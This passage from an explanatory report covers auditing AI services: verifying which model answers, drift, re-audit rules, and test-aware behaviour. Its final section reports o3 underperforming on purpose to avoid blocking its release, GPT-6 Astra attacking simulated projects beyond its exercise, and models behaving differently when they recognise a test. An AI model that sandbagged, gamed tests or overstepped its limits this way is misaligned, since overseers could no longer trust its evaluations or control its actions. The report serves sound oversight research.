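1. The customer sends a random number, so that the provider cannot reuse old evidence.
2. The hardware computes hashes of the software in the protected area.
3. It signs the hashes and the random number with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
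4. The customer verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.
5. She sends her request over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

The approved software must also check the hash of the weights before loading them. Otherwise the evidence identifies only the program that runs the model. And someone has to confirm that a given hash belongs to the model sold under a given name. For a closed model, the developer could give an auditor access to do this.

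The customer still has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to physical attack. Large models also run on several chips at once, and the evidence may not cover the connections between them. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examined such a system built from NVIDIA's B300 GPUs. It reports that a customer can verify that the GPUs are in their protected mode, but cannot yet verify the program that manages the links between them or the routing tables it sets.

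Attestation need not slow a service much. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that the protected mode reduced throughput by 1–3% when well configured and by 30–40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology. But the low figure is credible, because Cai and colleagues measured a loss of under 3% on an older chip handling 64 requests at once. The greater obstacle is that a provider must have suitable hardware and choose to offer the evidence.

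### Cryptographic proof

A cryptographic proof lets the customer check the model without trusting the provider or the chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, such as the root of a Merkle tree. It then sends a proof that the answer was computed from the customer's request with those weights.

Checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Language models spend much of their time multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers. Suppose the provider claims that multiplying matrices A and B gives C. The customer can choose a random column of numbers r and compare A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the results will almost certainly differ, provided she chooses the numbers in r from a large enough range. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full calculation takes about 69 billion multiplications, and the check takes about 50 million. Modern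 proof systems use related methods that don't require the customer to have the weights.

Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype, on November 2, 2026. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes another system from the same month. The figures for FlashProve come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
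|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| Cost compared with running the model | About 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
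| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The overhead ratios use different baselines, so they do not show that Sable has lower overhead. Both systems are far faster than earlier ones. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites an earlier system that took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the model FlashProve used. At FlashProve's rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

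FlashProve and Sable both prove calculations with whole numbers, which have exact answers, whereas commercial services use rounded arithmetic. A provider therefore cannot simply attach these proofs to its existing answers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the first choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the ordinary model 86% of the time.

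The customer also needs to know what a proof covers. In its main benchmark, FlashProve checked one generated token per request. It can check every token of an ordinary reply, but only under a looser standard. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices, but its proofs would reveal a closed model's weights after about 20,000 requests. With either system, the customer has to trust the checking software. Anthropic does not promise that FlashProve's paper, its formally verified protocol and its running code all match.

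Song's FlashProve-Next, designed for ordinary rounded arithmetic, checks a random sample of the calculation and allows small errors. At its default settings, a provider could substitute just under half the tokens of every response and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

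*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes an approach that takes less computation than a full proof. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and then reveals a few of them. For a model with 7 billion parameters, making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system. But because the check examines only a few values, it can miss a small change in the calculation.

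Full proofs become affordable if an auditor requests only a few. At Sable's cost of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, proofs for 100,000 refund requests of that length would cost $6,400 a day. The auditor could instead pick 100 answers at random after the provider has sent them, and demand proofs of only those, which would cost $6.40. If another model had written 10% of the day's answers, the chance of picking none of them would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. This check would give much stronger evidence than 200 black-box requests can, but the provider would have to serve a version of the model whose computation it can prove.

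### What the model's identity does not settle

The right model can still give much worse answers than customers expect. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers that Zhang and colleagues examined, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% on Google's own endpoint. The researchers suspect that the resellers had reduced the model's reasoning to save money, but could not confirm it.

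Instructions can also change how a model behaves without changing which model is running. API-TAIL flagged one endpoint, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with longer ones. The test could not distinguish the added instructions from a different model. Song's system includes hidden instructions in the provider's commitment, so a customer could verify that the instructions had not changed, but not that they were fair.

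Filters and tools lie largely outside these checks. If a filter blocks a refund request before it reaches the model, the model performs no calculation to prove. If the order lookup returns the wrong date, the model may correctly apply the 30-day rule to that date and refuse a refund the customer deserved. Song excludes the truth of tool results from what the proofs guarantee. If the genuine model misreads the return policy for one brand of kettle, the provider could still supply a valid proof for every wrong refusal.

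## How long does an audit result stay true?

Identity tests can at best establish which model is answering at the time of the test, but people rely on an audit for much longer. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year. An AI service has no equivalent of the seal that shows whether someone has tampered with a fuel pump since its inspection. The company that relies on the audit also often doesn't control the model.

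### Version drift and product drift

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two ways a provider can make an audit out of date. In version drift, the provider changes how it serves the same model under the same name, for example by adding a safety filter or changing the default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model that a name stands for.

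Providers have documented both kinds of drift. When Anthropic restored service for its model Fable 5 on July 1, 2026, it kept the weights but added a new safety filter, which is version drift. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and eight weeks later began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is product drift. The old name still works, so a customer's software keeps running without an error.

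A product can drift even when its operator follows the provider's advice. On June 1, 2026, Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash and recommended Gemini 3.5 Flash as one of two replacements. On October 8, it redirected requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A retailer that switched from 2.0 to 3.5 on June 1 would have been using its third model by October 8, after changing its own software only once.

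### Early evidence from GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the June version added formatting marks around its code. After the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs were correct, compared with 52% in March. The June version was therefore better at programming, but worse for customers whose software expected bare code.

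Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June versions. Those figures come from a revised test. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the paper's first version, pointed out that every number in the original test was prime. The critique added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so neither could really do the task. Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers too, but many of theirs had small factors such as 2 or 5, which make them easy to recognise. The critique had excluded such numbers. The results are good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed, but not that it had lost an ability.

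Individual answers can also change more than the average does. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the new version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. A refund agent could keep the same failure rate but start refusing different customers.

Some apparent drift is only chance. In an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. An auditor needs a baseline like this before attributing a difference to drift.

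Later models have also changed while keeping the same name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that OpenAI can reassign to updated versions. In the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### The same audit a year later

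In Facchini's experiment, a model takes the role of a venture capitalist. It receives a startup's pitch with the founder's name and university, then decides whether to invest and how much, in euros. Each of the 36 names signals a gender and one of six origins. The university is either an elite one (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country. Each run presents all 216 combinations of name and university 25 times, for 5,400 requests.

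| Date | Models | Pitches | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 14, 2025 | 4 | 1 | 21,600 |
| September 14, 2026 | 6 | 1 | 32,400 |
| October 18–19, 2026 | 6 | 6 | 194,400 |

The experiment involved 248,400 requests over 13 months. By the second round, Facchini could no longer audit three of the four original models in the same way. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini used.

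The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same dated name, and Facchini sent it exactly the same text as before. The table shows five of the nine effects the audit measured, in standard deviations of the amount invested. In September 2026, the first figure of 0.37 corresponded to about €13,000.

| Effect on the amount | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | +0.47 | +0.37 | +0.38 |
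| French name, compared with white American | +0.30 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| University in China, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| University in Britain, compared with US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Female founder | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.18 |

Taken together, the nine effects differed significantly between the two Septembers (p = 0.005). If nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference this large about five times in a thousand.

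It is much less certain which effects changed. The 150 answers about each founder name are not independent, and with nine effects to test, one may well look significant by chance. After Facchini corrected for both problems, no single effect showed a significant change.

The cause is also unknown. Facchini did not record the model name given in the 2025 responses, and the answers alone cannot show whether the model was served differently or silently replaced. Facchini also formed the drift hypothesis after collecting the data from both Septembers. The October run supports a real change, since most effects moved much less in five weeks than in the previous year, but one repeat is not enough to establish how much the model normally varies.

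The preference for elite universities was more durable. It was positive in all 16 runs of the original pitch, with models from five providers, but its size ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations. Across all six pitches, it was positive in 35 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and statistically significant in 33.

The form of the preference could also change. The original DeepSeek model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave the elite founders it funded about €30,000 more than the others it funded. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts given to funded founders would have reported a large improvement. The refund agent could likewise shift from giving a group of customers smaller refunds to refusing them more often.

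Some audit results may become outdated within five weeks. Between September and October 2026, the elite premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, although the model's name stayed the same. The change remained significant after the strictest correction. The premium of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol halved, but it had moved almost as much within a single run in September, so that model's results may just be unstable.

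Facchini concludes that a whole class of models has the bias, though each piece of evidence comes from one model on one date. Facchini proposes auditing many models for the same property. This seems sensible for widespread biases such as the elite premium, which Facchini chose partly because it was large and common to all the models. But if the refund agent misreads the return policy for one brand of kettle, that fault may disappear with the next model, and a different one may replace it.

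### How much notice providers give

Facchini also examined the public documentation and contracts of the five model providers and Together AI. The minimum notice they stated for retiring a generally available model ranged from none to six months, less than the year between the audit's two main rounds.

| Company | Stated minimum notice | Notice in practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
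| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement among the models studied |
| Together AI | 2–3 weeks, or 3 days for redirects | Not established for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None for stable models | Gemini 2.0 Flash: about 3.5 months |

OpenAI and Mistral gave half their stated notice in the two cases that Facchini could check. OpenAI allows itself to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but gave no reason for doing so with GPT-4.1. It gave the full six months for GPT-5 and o3. Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* promises six months' notice for generally available models, though it is unclear whether that rule already applied when Mistral announced the retirement in February 2026. On September 29, 2026, Mistral's *Changelog* listed a document-reading model as retiring the next day, although the company may have warned customers elsewhere.

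None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model or a notice period for a specific model. The companies made their promises in documentation that they can edit at any time. One person classified the passages, with help from a language model. Large customers may negotiate better terms. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, sets a date at each model's launch, typically a year ahead, before which it will not retire the model.

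These periods apply to retirement, so they give no warning of version drift. Anthropic keeps the weights fixed for each model name, but may change the software that routes requests, the safety classifiers and the way the service samples its answers. It says these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. According to Facchini, OpenAI changes its server configuration a few times a year, which can alter a model's output.

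### An update that passed its checks

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released a sycophantic model update. The model had done well on most of the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the test results and user reactions and released the update. By Sunday, April 27, it could see the problem and changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

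OpenAI initially said that several changes had together caused the problem, though each had looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The trial with users had a related weakness, because people may like being flattered.

An auditor who repeated the same tests after the update would probably have passed it too. A customer waiting for an announcement might also have missed the change. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected it to be fairly subtle, and its release notes lacked detail. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release.

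### Re-auditing by date or after a change

Four changes that could affect the refund agent illustrate what different remedies can detect. The retailer might edit the agent's instructions. The provider might point the model's name to a different model, or add a filter without announcing it. Customers might start sending requests written by their own AI agents.

A yearly re-audit can catch all four if their effects are large enough for the sample to detect, but it may catch them late. Suppose a change raises the agent's failure rate from 0.2% to 0.5%, which adds 300 mistakes a day. If the change is equally likely to happen at any time of year, the agent will have made about 55,000 extra mistakes, on average, by the next audit.

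Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the provider announces a retirement or redirect, or when the technical identifier returned with each answer changes. This is faster, but it can require a lot of work. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year. If each update required people to check 3,000 refund decisions, they would spend 1,250 hours checking.

Unannounced changes need a different trigger. The retailer could send the agent the same 1,000 test requests every night and compare the decisions with those made at the time of the audit. Software can do this because the comparison doesn't require judging which decisions are right. If the agent normally reverses 3% of its decisions by chance, about 30 will change on an ordinary night. A night with 60 reversals would be strong evidence that something had changed, and the retailer could then ask people to investigate.

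### Pinned versions

Pinning means requesting a specific version of a model, such as the GPT-4.1 release of April 14, 2025, instead of a general name that the provider moves to newer models. Several providers offer this, including Mistral, which warns that general names may expose customers to silent updates and recommends pinning for precise control. Pinning would protect a customer from a change like the one to GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

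A pin prevents product drift only until the provider retires the model. Mistral Large 2411 was available for about 18 months, and GPT-4.1 will have lasted 21 months when OpenAI shuts it down in January 2027. A model name with a number in it is not always a pin, as the redirect of Gemini 3.7 Flash shows. Version drift can also affect a pinned model, and may have affected GPT-4.1 in Facchini's study.

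The retailer can avoid both kinds of drift by running an open-weight model on its own machines. The retailer then decides when the service changes, but it also has to maintain the service and fix its security flaws. Pinning doesn't address the retailer's own edits or changes in customers' requests.

### Certificates that expire automatically

Under a re-audit rule, the old result usually stands until someone replaces it. Brundage and colleagues propose automatic expiry instead. The refund agent's certificate could then list the conditions under which it stays valid: the exact instructions, the model version, the retailer's filters, a maximum of 60 reversals in the nightly test and an approval rate between 55% and 65%. Software could check these conditions every day.

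Such a certificate would lapse immediately if the retailer edited its instructions. An unannounced filter or a change in customers' requests would make it lapse only if the effect breached one of the limits. The retailer has a reason to overlook a breach, so the daily results should go directly to the auditor or into a tamper-evident log.

The retailer would also need a plan for when the certificate lapses, since people could not review every request. It could return to the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, unless the provider had already retired that version.

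Brundage and colleagues propose combining automatic expiry with continuous monitoring of whatever changes quickly, reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and periodic examinations of what changes slowly, such as company governance. This combination is not common practice.

### Substantial modification in EU law

The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the law's requirements before sale. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A deployer that makes such a modification takes on the provider's legal duties.

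The rule will have little practical effect until the postponed duties for high-risk systems apply. A certificate from an outside body can be valid for up to four years for a stand-alone system and five years for one built into a regulated product. For most stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, the company does its own assessment, so there is no such certificate.

If the rule applied to the refund agent, also letting the agent close customers' accounts would probably count as a substantial modification, because it would change the agent's purpose. A reworded instruction would count only if it affected compliance. The company has to judge whether it does, and such judgements can be wrong, as OpenAI's was when it expected its GPT-4o update to be subtle.

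A new model from the provider could also require a new assessment, but the company has to know about it first. Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for changes to the model underneath a high-risk system. A change in customers' requests would not count as a modification, although the monitoring the company must do after sale might reveal the effects of such a change.

### Change plans approved in advance

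The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows makers of medical devices to get some future changes approved in advance. Congress gave it explicit authority for these "predetermined change control plans" in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

1. A description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the method of retraining, the results required for release and the procedure for updating devices.
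3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Suppose a company makes software that finds tumours in scans. Its plan allows retraining on images from new scanners if the software still detects at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed test set. The company then doesn't need to apply again to release a retrained version that meets this condition. If the version detects only 88%, the company may not release it under the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

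The FDA has already authorised devices with such plans. An early example, from 2020, was Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart.

A similar plan could let the retailer edit the refund agent's instructions or move the agent to a named successor model, provided the new version passed an agreed test of 9,150 cases with no more than four failures. The plan would not cover a filter the provider added without warning, since the retailer cannot test a change it doesn't know about. As with the GPT-4o update, the tests would also miss any problem nobody had thought to measure.

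### What each remedy would catch

| Remedy | Retailer edits instructions | Provider redirects the name | Provider adds an unannounced filter | Customers' requests change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly re-audit | Yes, up to a year late | Yes, up to a year late | Yes, up to a year late | Yes, up to a year late |
| Re-audit after a change | Yes | Yes, if the retailer sees the notice | Only through regular tests | Only through monitoring of real requests |
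| Pinned version | No | Prevents it until retirement | No | No |
| Automatic expiry | Yes | Yes, if notices or tests reveal it | If it breaches a limit | If they breach a limit |
| EU rule on substantial modification | If it affects compliance or purpose | Same condition, once the company knows | Same condition, once the company knows | No |
| FDA-style change plan | Yes, before release | Only if planned | No | No |

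The unannounced filter is the hardest change for the retailer to catch quickly. The nightly test is the best chance, but it works only for changes that affect many requests. If a new filter wrongly blocked one request in 10,000, it would affect ten customers a day, but the chance that it blocked any of the 1,000 test requests would be only about one in ten. The retailer would be more likely to learn of the filter from a customer's complaint.

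## What if a system behaves differently when inspected?

A test, whether nightly or yearly, is informative only if the service handles test requests the same way it handles customers' requests. Inspectors in other fields learned long before language models existed that they cannot assume this.

### Laboratories, cars and a lottery

US clinics that treat heroin addiction with methadone send patients' urine to outside laboratories, which check it for drugs. A government agency can test a laboratory by sending it samples of known content. In open proficiency testing, the laboratory knows that a sample is a test. In blind proficiency testing, the sample looks like any other patient's. Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985), of the US Centers for Disease Control, described a blind test of 13 laboratories in *Crisis in Drug Testing*. The clinics passed on the prepared samples as if they came from patients.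 Error rates varied enormously between laboratories:

| Drug | Missed when present | Reported when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Barbiturates | 11–94% | 0–6% |
| Amphetamines | 19–100% | 0–37% |
| Methadone | 0–33% | 0–66% |
| Cocaine | 0–100% | 0–6% |
| Codeine | 0–100% | 0–7% |
| Morphine | 5–100% | 0–10% |

At least one laboratory missed every sample that contained cocaine. The researchers concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew to be tests than with routine ones. This can happen without fraud, since a manager might give a labelled test sample to the best analyst and ask for a second run. Many laboratories also could not detect drugs at the concentrations their contracts specified, so carelessness was only part of the problem.

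Volkswagen deliberately programmed its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. Regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published speed pattern. Volkswagen's software recognised these conditions from signals such as steering wheel position, and ran the pollution controls fully only then. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made it hard to blame the Volkswagens' results on the instruments or the roads.

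Volkswagen offered technical explanations and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulators tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the deceptive software.

The European Union had been preparing road tests since 2011, and made them compulsory for new models in 2017 and for all new cars in 2019. The tester drives for 90 to 120 minutes in towns, on rural roads and on motorways. At first the rules allowed a car to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, because road conditions vary and portable instruments are less precise. In the US, the Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers in 2015 that it would add tests under other driving conditions. In 2017, after such testing, it accused Fiat Chrysler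 of failing to disclose software that affected the emissions of about 104,000 diesel vehicles.

The third case is the lottery fraud by Eddie Tipton, who worked on security for an association that ran draws for several US states. He wrote the software that generated the winning numbers and added code that made them predictable on three dates a year, if the draw also fell on certain weekdays and was late enough in the evening. When those conditions were met, he could narrow the winning combination to a few hundred possibilities. The software passed certification because it worked properly on other days.

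An unusual claim exposed Tipton when lawyers acting for a trust in Belize tried to collect a $16.5 million prize from a December 2010 draw. Iowa's lottery refused to pay without knowing who had bought the ticket. In 2014 investigators released video from the shop that sold it, and colleagues recognised Tipton's voice. Prosecutors then found that his friends and relatives had won prizes in other states on the same few dates, and experts found the code on a machine that Wisconsin had kept. Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017.

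Blind samples, a road trip and an unclaimed prize exposed these problems because they gave evidence about ordinary operation. Repeating the official test would not have exposed any of them.

### Can a language model recognise a test?

In the Volkswagen and lottery cases, somebody programmed the system to behave differently. A language model may learn to behave differently during tests without anybody intending it, because its training text includes descriptions of AI tests and because developers train it on artificial tasks that resemble those tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to assume, that it is being tested.

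In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources and asked models to identify the tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall, compared with 0.92 for people. The best score on transcripts of agents at work was 0.95.

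*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. A model reads each of 746 transcripts and answers up to five questions about it, such as whether the exchange arose from a genuine need. Its score for each transcript is the share of its answers that point to a test. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 overall. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

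The models may partly be recognising something other than a test. Every model rated real transcripts written by Claude, Anthropic's model, as more like real use than those written by Claude's rivals. Li and colleagues calculated that which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in the scores. The choice of questions also shifted results by up to 0.08, more than the gap between many of the models, so the ranking is less certain than the general result.

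The evidence that models can recognise many tests is strong, because every model did far better than chance and two sets of transcripts gave similar results. But the researchers asked the models directly whether a transcript came from a test, and a model that can answer that question may not consider it unprompted. The method also assumes that the models answer honestly. The public transcripts may not resemble the traffic of any particular service. For example, a two-line complaint about a cracked kettle contains far fewer clues that it is a test than a multiple-choice exam question does.

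### What models write about being tested

Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks that the task looks like a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, an OpenAI post by Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), tracked such remarks through part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on a newer model, includes results from Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation. It also gives rates for a simulation in which OpenAI replayed past tasks from Codex, its coding agent.

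| Setting | Model | Share with remarks about being tested |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment tests, start of the training stage | o3 | 2% |
| Alignment tests, end of the training stage | o3 | 20.6% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Replayed Codex tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
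| Replayed Codex tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| The original Codex tasks | Several models | 0.76% |

The three groups of rows use different tests and methods, so only comparisons within a group mean much. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the OpenAI system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. From this, thezvi infers that future Astra models will always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes course. The trend is in that direction, but about half of GPT-6 Astra's samples in Apollo's tests contained no remark suggesting such awareness.

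However, a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it is unaware of one, for the same reason that written reasoning is an unreliable record of shortcuts. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for the model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in 6.5% of turns the model's internal activity suggested awareness of a test but its text did not mention it. In 0.3%, the activity suggested awareness and the text mentioned it. Another 9.4% were unclear. On these figures, the text mentioned the test in fewer than one in twenty of the cases that the internal measurements picked up, though those measurements can also be wrong.

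A fall in how often a model reasons about oversight is just as hard to interpret. In one of the o3 tests, which strongly encouraged the model to falsify a log, reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between the end of the training stage and release, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing about oversight.

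The evidence that models sometimes remark on being tested is very strong, since anyone with access to their reasoning can read the remarks. But counting these remarks is a poor way to measure how often models recognise a test, and probably underestimates it.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, Anthropic reported that the model generally behaved unusually well after identifying a test. This correlation doesn't show that recognising a test caused the better behaviour, because the tests that are easiest to recognise could also be the easiest to pass. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article on the news site Transformer, reports that the model called out the testers or refused to answer about 13% of the time.

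Anthropic's researchers therefore identified patterns of activity inside the model associated with concepts such as fake or suspicious content, and suppressed them while the model worked on the tests. The model then mentioned testing much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. But it still behaved at least as well as its predecessors, so awareness of being tested explained only part of its improvement. The size of that part is uncertain, because suppressing internal activity can affect the model in other ways too.

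Anthropic suspects a fairly innocent explanation: recognising a test makes the model's ethical principles more salient to it. Transformer quotes the company as saying that this influence is still a problem. An inspector would agree, because her estimate of the failure rate would be too low whatever the cause.

The effect can also go the other way. In another of the o3 tests, the model learned that a high score would block its release. Deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% of samples at the end of the training stage to 10.8% in the released model, while reasoning about grading or oversight more than doubled. In other tests, such reasoning became more common but misbehaviour changed little.

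A test can make a model look more dangerous than it is if the model misbehaves because it believes the setting is simulated. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model went beyond the exercise, for example by attacking simulated open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The model often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute could not say how much this influenced the model's actions. Dismissing the result for that reason would be rash because, as the institute points out, models from other companies have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions.

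Experiments have shown that awareness of being tested affects behaviour in particular models and tests, but the size and direction of the effect vary too much for a standard correction. Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra, but said the results were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because the model showed a high rate of test awareness and the testing period was three days.

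### Unannounced inspection

An inspector who arrives without warning gives a company no time to prepare. With the refund agent, she could have permanent access to the log and choose at random which days to examine. This would prevent the retailer from switching to a better model, or adding staff to check refunds, just for the week of the audit.

Surprise inspections require constant readiness, which costs money and can be intrusive. Elite athletes in anti-doping programmes must name a place where testers can find them for an hour every day. The retailer would need to keep its records and systems available at all times, and staff would have to stop other work when the inspector arrived. She might also see customers' personal details that had not yet been removed. Her contract could restrict what she copies, or software could hide these details automatically, although some may be relevant to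 the decision.

An unannounced visit surprises the company's staff, but a language model responds to the text it receives. If the inspector sends obviously artificial requests, the model may recognise them as tests even when the staff had no warning. A surprise visit to Tipton's lottery would also have revealed little on an ordinary day, when his rigged code was inactive.

### Blind test cases in ordinary traffic

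The equivalent of the prepared urine sample is a refund request from a customer who doesn't exist. The inspector knows the right decision in advance, and neither the agent nor the employees who handle its difficult cases know that the request is a test.

Human experts often fail to spot well-made blind cases, which are tests disguised as real work. Analysts at the Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the police, recognised 51 of the 901 blind cases completed there between 2015 and 2018. Staff in a separate quality division had studied how real evidence arrived and made the tests arrive the same way. Whether AI models would do better than the analysts depends on how closely the inspector can imitate real customers.

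Mixing a few test cases into heavy traffic is not enough by itself to measure the failure rate accurately. Suppose an inspector hides 100 test requests among 100,000 real ones, and the model classifies 80% of the test requests and 20% of the real ones as tests. More than 99% of the requests it classifies as tests are real. But if it fails on 0.1% of the requests it classifies as tests and 1% of the rest, the expected failure rate is 0.28% on the test requests and 0.82% on the real ones, so the inspector would report about a third of the true rate. The bias would disappear only if the model classified the same share of both groups as tests.

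The refund inspector can check whether the agent behaves differently when inspected by comparing open and blind tests. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, used this design with 50 volunteer commercial laboratories. They submitted samples both openly and blind, some without drugs and others with drugs at concentrations typical of casual use. The inspector could send matched requests, half labelled as tests. If the agent made fewer mistakes on the labelled half, she would know that its behaviour depended on the label. If it did equally well on both halves, it might be consistent, or it might have recognised the disguised tests too.

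Realistic cases are expensive. If the inspector bought 3,000 kettles at $40 each, she would spend $120,000 before postage, though correct refunds would return some of it. Invented orders would be cheaper, but somebody at the retailer would have to create them and keep secret which ones they were. She would also need the retailer's permission or a legal power, since a false refund claim could otherwise be fraud.

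Copying real customers' messages makes the cases more convincing but uses personal data for a purpose the customers may not expect. Removing names may not be enough if a message describes an unusual illness or accident. Messages from wholly invented customers avoid this problem but are somewhat less realistic.

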